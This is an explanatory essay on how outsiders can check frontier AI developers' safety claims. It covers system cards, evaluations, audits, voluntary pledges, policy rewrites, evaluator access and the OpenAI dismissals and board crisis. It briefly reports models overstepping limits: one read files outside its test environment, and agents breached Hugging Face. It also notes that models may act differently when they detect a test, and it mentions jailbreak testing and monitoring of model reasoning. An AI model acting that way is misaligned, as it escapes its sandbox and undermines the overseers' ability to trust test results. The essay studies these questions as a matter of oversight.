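# From informal safety assurances to independent audits of AI developers

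## What AI developers claim about safety and how outsiders can check it

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models and publish statements about how safe those models are. Assurance means the grounds an outsider has for believing such a statement. Informal grounds include a chief executive's word, a voluntary pledge, or a good working relationship with outside testers. Formal grounds include audits like those of company accounts, in which an independent firm checks the books against published rules and can face penalties for careless work. AI safety has so far relied mostly on informal assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found a growing amount of outside testing but no full auditing of these companies.

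The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best, so the group of companies changes as the technology advances. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Developers make many of their safety claims in system cards, which are reports they publish alongside new models. Other claims appear in company policies and blog posts.

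One kind of safety claim concerns what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, measures the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model past the first, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. A model past the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats the model as past CB-1 but not CB-2.

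What a developer claims about a model's safeguards depends on what it claims the model can do. Fable, the version open to the public, has filters that block most biology research tasks. When Anthropic released the first Fable model in June 2026, it called the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

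A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied the file could run the model without the filters. Anthropic judges that its protections, which include security controls against weight theft, keep the risk from CB-1 capabilities low.

Developers also make claims about how they use models inside the company, often months before the public sees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools (operate other software). Such claims have grown in importance. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models,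 and OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) alone. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

The last kind of claim is about how a company makes decisions. OpenAI writes that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. It says an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either does so. Many developers make such promises in a frontier safety policy, a document that ties levels of dangerous capability to protective measures. Twelve companies had published one by December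 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Why outsiders cannot judge most of these claims

Much of the evidence is confidential. Some of it should be, because a full account of how a biological filter works would help people get around it. Developers also have commercial reasons to hide their training methods. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September system card in-house. An outside review of an earlier card, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that some headline results depended on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods or configurations that the public cannot obtain. The review noted that similar practices are common across the industry, and that Anthropic gave more information on model comparisons than OpenAI or Google did.

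Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because interpreting the evidence takes expertise. For example, when Anthropic assessed a model against its CB-2 threshold, experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic weighed these ratings together with automated tests and weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment, and decided that the model fell short of the threshold. A layperson cannot tell whether that decision is sound, and practised readers of system cards struggle too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* with the same verdict on the next model, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it.

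An AI developer holds the evidence about its models' safety and gains the most from a favorable reading of it. A late launch loses the company money and market position, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. These incentives do not make any given claim false, and Anthropic's September card includes unfavorable admissions. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI behavior from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. Readers still cannot know what a developer has left out of a card.

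### The parts of an assurance arrangement

Any arrangement for giving outsiders confidence in a claim has seven parts: the claim, evidence for it, criteria for judging the evidence, an examiner, a report, someone who relies on the report, and a consequence if the claim fails. For company accounts, all seven have a settled form. The table compares each part for company accounts and for a typical claim about an AI safeguard.

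| Part | Company accounts | A safeguard against biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The accounts fairly present the company's finances | The safeguard blocks dangerous biological help |
| Evidence | Ledgers, contracts, bank records | Attempted attacks, filter logs, test records |
| Criteria | Published accounting standards | Mainly the developer's own safety policy |
| Examiner | An outside accounting firm | Mostly the developer's staff, with some outside testers |
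| Report | An audit opinion | A system card |
| Who relies on it | Investors and lenders | Users, business customers, governments, the public |
| Consequence | Investors can withhold money; a regulator can discipline the auditor | The developer can delay or restrict the release |

Public discussion of outside testing tends to consider only who does the testing. The criteria deserve as much attention, because two honest examiners can study the same logs and reach opposite conclusions unless someone has settled how many successful attacks are too many. The consequences of a bad result also matter, since a developer that alone decides them can publish the result and carry on as before.

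### One claim, eight kinds of check

The eight kinds of check that people propose for AI differ in these parts. We can compare them using the claim that a safeguard blocks dangerous help with biology. In the Fable models, this safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a biology request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

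In **self-assessment**, the developer examines its own work. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's staff attacked the classifiers, and a bug bounty program offered outsiders rewards for finding flaws. Help Net Security reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguard across many kinds of request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Testing of this kind catches faults early, and the developer can repeat it at every stage of training. But failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out narrower ones, and the number of hours is little evidence of the attackers' skill. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) later reported Anthropic's claims that Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 and that its safeguards were just as robust. The drop in blocks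 could mean that the new classifiers raise fewer false alarms, as Anthropic's statement implies, or that they let more harmful requests through.

An **evaluation** is a test of what a model or safeguard does, whoever runs it. An outside evaluator would attack the classifiers with its own methods and report how many dangerous requests got through. The outsider brings different skills and has no launch to protect. The test doesn't establish whether that number is acceptable, and the result depends on the testing conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Models are also increasingly likely to identify a situation as a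 possible test, and may then behave differently. This is a bigger problem for claims about a model's own behavior than for claims about a filter that screens its requests.

To **verify** is to confirm that a particular statement is true. A verifier would check the records behind the 1,000 hours and find out who carried out the attacks. It would also check that the classifiers tested are the ones now running on the public service, and that they cover every route by which customers reach the model. These checks may be more useful than another round of attacks, because attackers can avoid a strong filter on one route by using another that has none.

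A third-party **audit** combines evaluation and verification and applies them to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. For the biological safeguard, an auditor would ask who can exempt a customer from the classifiers (Anthropic exempts vetted life-science organizations), how quickly staff fix reported jailbreaks, and whether the company ever cut testing short to meet a launch date. The auditor would then judge the answers against stated criteria, publish a conclusion, and state how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for that purpose. A change to the model or the classifiers can make the conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

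**Certification** is a formal statement that the safeguard meets a standard, so a hospital choosing an AI supplier could rely on the certificate without reading the audit. The model is the German TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces its origins to a brewery explosion in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The system that grew from it now covers vehicles and medical devices. A developer can replace a classifier overnight, whereas a boiler changes little between inspections, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates that lapse or drop to a lower grade when the facts behind them change. Certification also requires a settled standard, and standards for AI safeguards are still new.

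In **accreditation**, a higher body confirms that the auditor or certifier is competent and independent. For example, it confirms that the auditor employs people who understand virology and people who can break classifiers, and that they hold no shares in the developer. This gives the hospital a reason to trust whoever issued the certificate, but no new information about the safeguard itself.

Under **licensing**, the government decides who may check developers and can withdraw that permission. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes and criticizes one such proposal. The government would define safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check for them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers certified by an IVO would receive partial protection from liability. An IVO that certified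 leaky biological classifiers could lose its license. Scholl doubts that this threat would be enough, because IVOs competing for developers' business would put speed and low cost ahead of safety.

In a **government inspection**, officials examine the safeguard themselves, with the added legal power to demand records that the developer would rather keep private. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues they have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But the companies take part voluntarily, so these tests are evaluations rather than inspections. Legal power would not guarantee a better test. Governments have trouble hiring and keeping specialists, and a rushed inspector could learn less about a classifier than a private evaluator with a month to attack it.

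### Who the main outside assessors are

The two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models in cooperation with developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, particularly in AI research. It has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models. Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them. Groups like these are small and mostly nonprofit, as CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and few people outside the field had heard of them until the autumn of 2026.

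In November 2026 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements with OpenAI to become embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. The evaluators have much less access than employees. None of the four organizations can read the company's internal Slack messages, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

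The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that works on standards and incentives for audits but does not conduct audits itself. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded it after seven years at OpenAI. He said he learned there that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). By its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

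## Assurance that rests on promises and personal relationships

Informal assurance, which no outsider has the power to check or enforce, takes four main forms in AI. First, a leader may make a public promise. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would expand outside evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Second, several companies may sign a pledge together, such as the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Third, a company may write its own safety policy, which it is free to change. Fourth, an outside evaluator may depend on its ties to particular employees, who answer its questions, find data for it and argue inside the company for giving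 it more access.

Businesses routinely rely on promises like these. A supplier ships goods before it is paid, and a regular customer pays because it wants the next shipment. Economists call this a relational contract, an agreement that no court enforces but each side keeps because the relationship is worth more than what it could gain by cheating.

### When a promise is worth keeping

Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a model until its safeguards pass a test. If it breaks the promise it makes a one-time gain, T, such as the revenue from an earlier launch. If it keeps the promise it stays trusted, which is worth V in every later period because customers buy more readily and governments interfere less. The developer cares less about later periods than about the present, so a benefit one period away counts for only δ times as much as the same benefit today, where δ is between 0 and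 1. Being trusted from the next period onward is therefore worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ) × V. If outsiders discover a breach with probability q, and never trust the developer again once they do, the developer keeps its word when

T ≤ q × δ/(1−δ) × V

The table sets V at 10 and the gain from breaking the promise at 60.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Weight on the future (δ) | Largest gain the developer will give up | Does it keep its word when T = 60? |
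|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | No |
| 1 | 0.6 | 15 | No |

With δ at 0.9, the promise holds only if outsiders have at least a two-in-three chance of discovering a breach. Even if discovery is certain, δ must be at least about 0.86.

The condition makes promises look more reliable than they are, because it assumes that outsiders never trust a developer again after a breach. If they start trusting it again after five periods, the limit in the top row falls from 90 to about 37, and the developer gains by breaking the promise. The condition also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach. A vague promise has a q close to zero, since there is nothing definite to discover.

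In frontier AI, all three factors make promises less reliable. T is large when rivals are close behind and a company could lose its lead by delaying a few weeks. δ is low if its leaders believe the next two or three years will decide who wins. q depends heavily on the developer, which chooses what to publish, which outsiders to admit and what its staff may tell them.

Some leaders will keep promises that fail the condition, because they think keeping them is right. But outsiders cannot see how strong that motive is, and leaders eventually leave their companies.

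### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was more specific than most AI safety promises. But OpenAI did not publish the total or a schedule, so nobody outside the company could calculate whether the team was getting its share. The team could have received very little in the first year and still been on track, if OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing power later.

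Outsiders learned what had happened from people who left. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it never received the 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

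Discovery therefore took ten months and depended on unhappy insiders who were willing to talk. Speaking out has consequences for them, and the company can make those consequences worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August of that year about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what OpenAI considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

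Later safety teams at OpenAI were also short-lived. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded Superalignment's successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Reorganizing teams does not necessarily mean abandoning safety work, and OpenAI has presented its latest merger of teams as a way of embedding safety more widely. But when a company pledges resources to a team and then closes that team, nobody is left to claim what is still owed.

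### The White House commitments of 2023

The 20% promise was a single case, but there is broader evidence from the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous flaws (red-teaming), protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on these commitments.

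The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest.

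| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%, but only 17% for the promise to protect model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic showed that it had a program to detect insider threats. The average was also low, at 34%, for a promise to reward outsiders who report flaws.

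These numbers measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting, so one that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score zero. Secrecy about security can be sensible, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, although half of the 16 did not make models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

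All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. This is what we would expect if companies keep promises they have nothing to gain from breaking, because describing what a model can do also advertises it. Protecting weights, by contrast, costs money and has no benefit that customers can see.

Nobody had arranged to monitor the pledge, either. The White House did not ask for progress reports, and the first comprehensive assessment came from academics two years later. That assessment cannot show that the pledge changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, but they may already have been doing most of what they pledged.

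### How Anthropic rewrote its own safety policy

A company's own policy can be more precise than a group pledge, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since its first release. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

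| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The original commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the commitment; replaces fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is well short of a danger threshold; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
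| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removes theft by sophisticated insiders from what the ASL-3 security standard must prevent |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; separates Anthropic's own plans from what it recommends for the industry; adds public risk reports and a roadmap of goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
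| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all regular-clearance staff received them; requires public notice of redactions |

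Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3 to models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The company excluded threats from insiders, reasoning that very few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level comes from many users getting around the filters.

Some of the changes followed failures to comply. Anthropic (2026) still lists four shortfalls that it admitted in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and used tests in one area that were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk from all four to be minimal, which seems fair for the three-day delay. In three of the four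 cases, though, the remedy included changing the text of the policy. A company that writes the rule, judges its own compliance and then amends the rule may be acting in good faith, but outsiders still end up with a different promise from the one they were given.

Version 3.0 changed the central commitment. Anthropic now lists measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to influence the outcome. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

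Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, it says it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it says it will match or exceed those measures. Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation applies, and says it will often lack the information to be sure.

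This rewrite can be defended in terms of the relational contract. A promise to stop while rivals carry on has an enormous T, so outsiders had reason to doubt that any company would keep it. A promise to stop only when rivals are also careful, or far behind, is easier to believe because the company gives up less by keeping it. One objection is that the original promise was valuable because it applied in a race, when outsiders most need it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research. The timing doesn't show what motivated the change, but it illustrates a problem with any policy a company can rewrite: the pressure to revise it grows as the models approach the point where the company would have to give something up to follow it.

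OpenAI had made a similar allowance earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent policy, the company said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic does publish every version of its policy with a dated list of changes, so anyone can compare the promises and criticize the company for weakening them. Changes need approval from its board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the list shows only how the text has changed, not whether the company does what the text requires. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year.

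### Promises that developers kept

Developers have kept a fair number of promises. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also set a goal of building an internal system that could find as many ways past its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It aimed to finish by January 1, 2027, and did so on October 6, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). To check the result, Anthropic compared the system with bounties it had run between April and September. The concrete goal and deadline made success easier to recognize, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

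Other cases involved real expense. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in late November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The extra six weeks are for moving technical staff to safety work and installing computing systems that better protect model weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, referred to "costly delays" and said that no particular danger had prompted the decision. The pause was a step toward the industry-wide slowdown he had called for in September.

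A costly action is better evidence than a statement, because a company that cared only about the next quarter would not take it. Outsiders can learn something about δ, the weight the company's present leaders put on the future, from such an action, but it does not bind those leaders or their successors to do the same next time. Amodei does not offer such restraint as a substitute for law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation before it discusses Anthropic's voluntary actions, and Amodei has asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

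Promises about outside access have had mixed results. In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR verify that it follows its safety commitments, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The next month the company agreed to give METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee, excluding categories such as the designs of its models. OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with METR and three other groups are harder to judge, because Altman's September pledge was spoken and left no agreed text to compare them with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall short of the pledge, which he understood to promise employee-level access. OpenAI presents them as a first phase, and as fulfilling what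 it agreed to at the White House.

### Evaluators who depend on good relations

Outside evaluators make it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise, but for most of the field's short history they too have worked on informal terms.

METR's early work shows how informal those terms could be. In 2023 the group, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early Claude model before their release. Many people came to think of it as an auditor, but in 2024 METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model, and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and the developers had made no formal commitment to take its results into account. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further to bring out hidden abilities),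 and it never had the version that OpenAI released.

METR's position has improved a good deal since then. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents could start running on their own without human permission. METR had needed approval for some of its earlier evaluation reports, but the companies had no right to approve the report on this study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published in May.

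The terms still protected the companies. Any of them could leave the study before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. METR calls this a silent exit. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies with no sign of a fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot tell whether a company missing from the report withdrew, declined or was never invited. A public exit would at least prompt people to ask why the company left.

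METR acknowledged that the reason for this option was that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". This influenced the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions that companies requested, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or a government might have found them useful.

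The same consideration came up in METR's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to study future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

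METR's need for access explains this caution better than money does. METR says it is funded by donations, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. But it cannot study unreleased models or internal records unless a developer lets it in, and developers can manage without METR. An evaluator in this position can publish only honest statements and still avoid some disputes so that it will be invited back.

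METR's findings still have value, and it had good reason to accept the terms. The alternative in early 2026 was no study, and some of the caution has a public purpose, because a company that expects to be embarrassed will hide its next incident. METR also tells readers about the pressure, so they can discount for it. Contract terms can reduce that pressure. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it used that right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Because both sides had agreed to this right beforehand, METR did not have to weigh the disclosure against Anthropic's goodwill.

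### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's relationship with a company is in practice a relationship with a few of its employees. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three people, whom news reports identified as the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get companies to agree to preserve the readable reasoning that models write before they answer. Researchers use this reasoning to catch models misbehaving.

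OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI began looking for a source after the technology publication The Information reported details on September 1 of how its Astra model works. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed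 in full, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any. Korbak says managers told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on monitoring, but he says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it and he had removed company secrets first. Wang says the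 stated reason in her case was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, because OpenAI has not shown its evidence and the researchers cannot prove that they leaked nothing. The company's concern is plausible, since the design of its models is among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic withholds the same kind of information from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. The researchers' suspicion is also plausible, since all three had recently criticized the company or the pace of AI development in public. Mowshowitz reported that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because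 of how OpenAI had treated earlier critics. This is evidence about the company's reputation, but little evidence of what happened in September.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three also warned the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from partnerships with outside assessors. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations, and six weeks after the dismissals it signed the agreement with METR.

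The effect on employees is harder to observe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Outside evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look, so if he is right, a broken promise is now less likely to be discovered, even though OpenAI has more evaluators than before. Employees could become afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Those who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and many will talk less.

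The letter therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI maintains that its policies were already clear. Written rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its researchers, since an employee who used an unapproved channel could no longer claim the rules were unclear. They would also make an evaluator less dependent on any one person. When Korbak left, METR lost its main technical contact at OpenAI, an insider who had argued that METR's investigators needed more access.

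## Boards, trusts and safety committees inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given written powers to bodies of their own, and these powers can outlast a working relationship with any one employee. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business that makes ChatGPT, and some of the Foundation's directors sit on a Safety and Security Committee. A separate Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff. At Anthropic, a group of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. These powers are formal because a contract, a charter or a company policy sets them out. But the companies designed the bodies, and most of what their members learn stays inside the company.

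The table compares them, using OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

| Body | Who picks its members | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove members or change its powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | The board itself | Research, models and staff, as far as its mission reasonably requires | A sale of the company or a change to its mission; it can also remove the company's directors | The board itself |
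| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation board | Its chair gets the information that company directors get | The release of a model | The Foundation board, which must warn California before any material change |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Nothing; it recommends | OpenAI's leaders |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, who consult Anthropic | Notice of certain major corporate actions | Nothing directly; it can replace most directors | The trustees; under the 2023 terms, also a large enough majority of shareholders |

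### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Three ran the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there. A majority could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat or vote.

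On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

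OpenAI's directors kept their legal authority throughout, and no court or shareholder overruled them. But the staff were about to leave, and much of the company's value lay in what they knew. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to much of its technology, so the staff could continue the same work there. They also stood to lose money, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

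Toner later said that the directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would have tried to undermine them if he had known. Secrecy helped them win the vote, but staff and investors were left with an accusation and no evidence. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. If so, the directors had the legal power to stop almost anything at OpenAI but depended on the chief executive to tell them what the company was doing.

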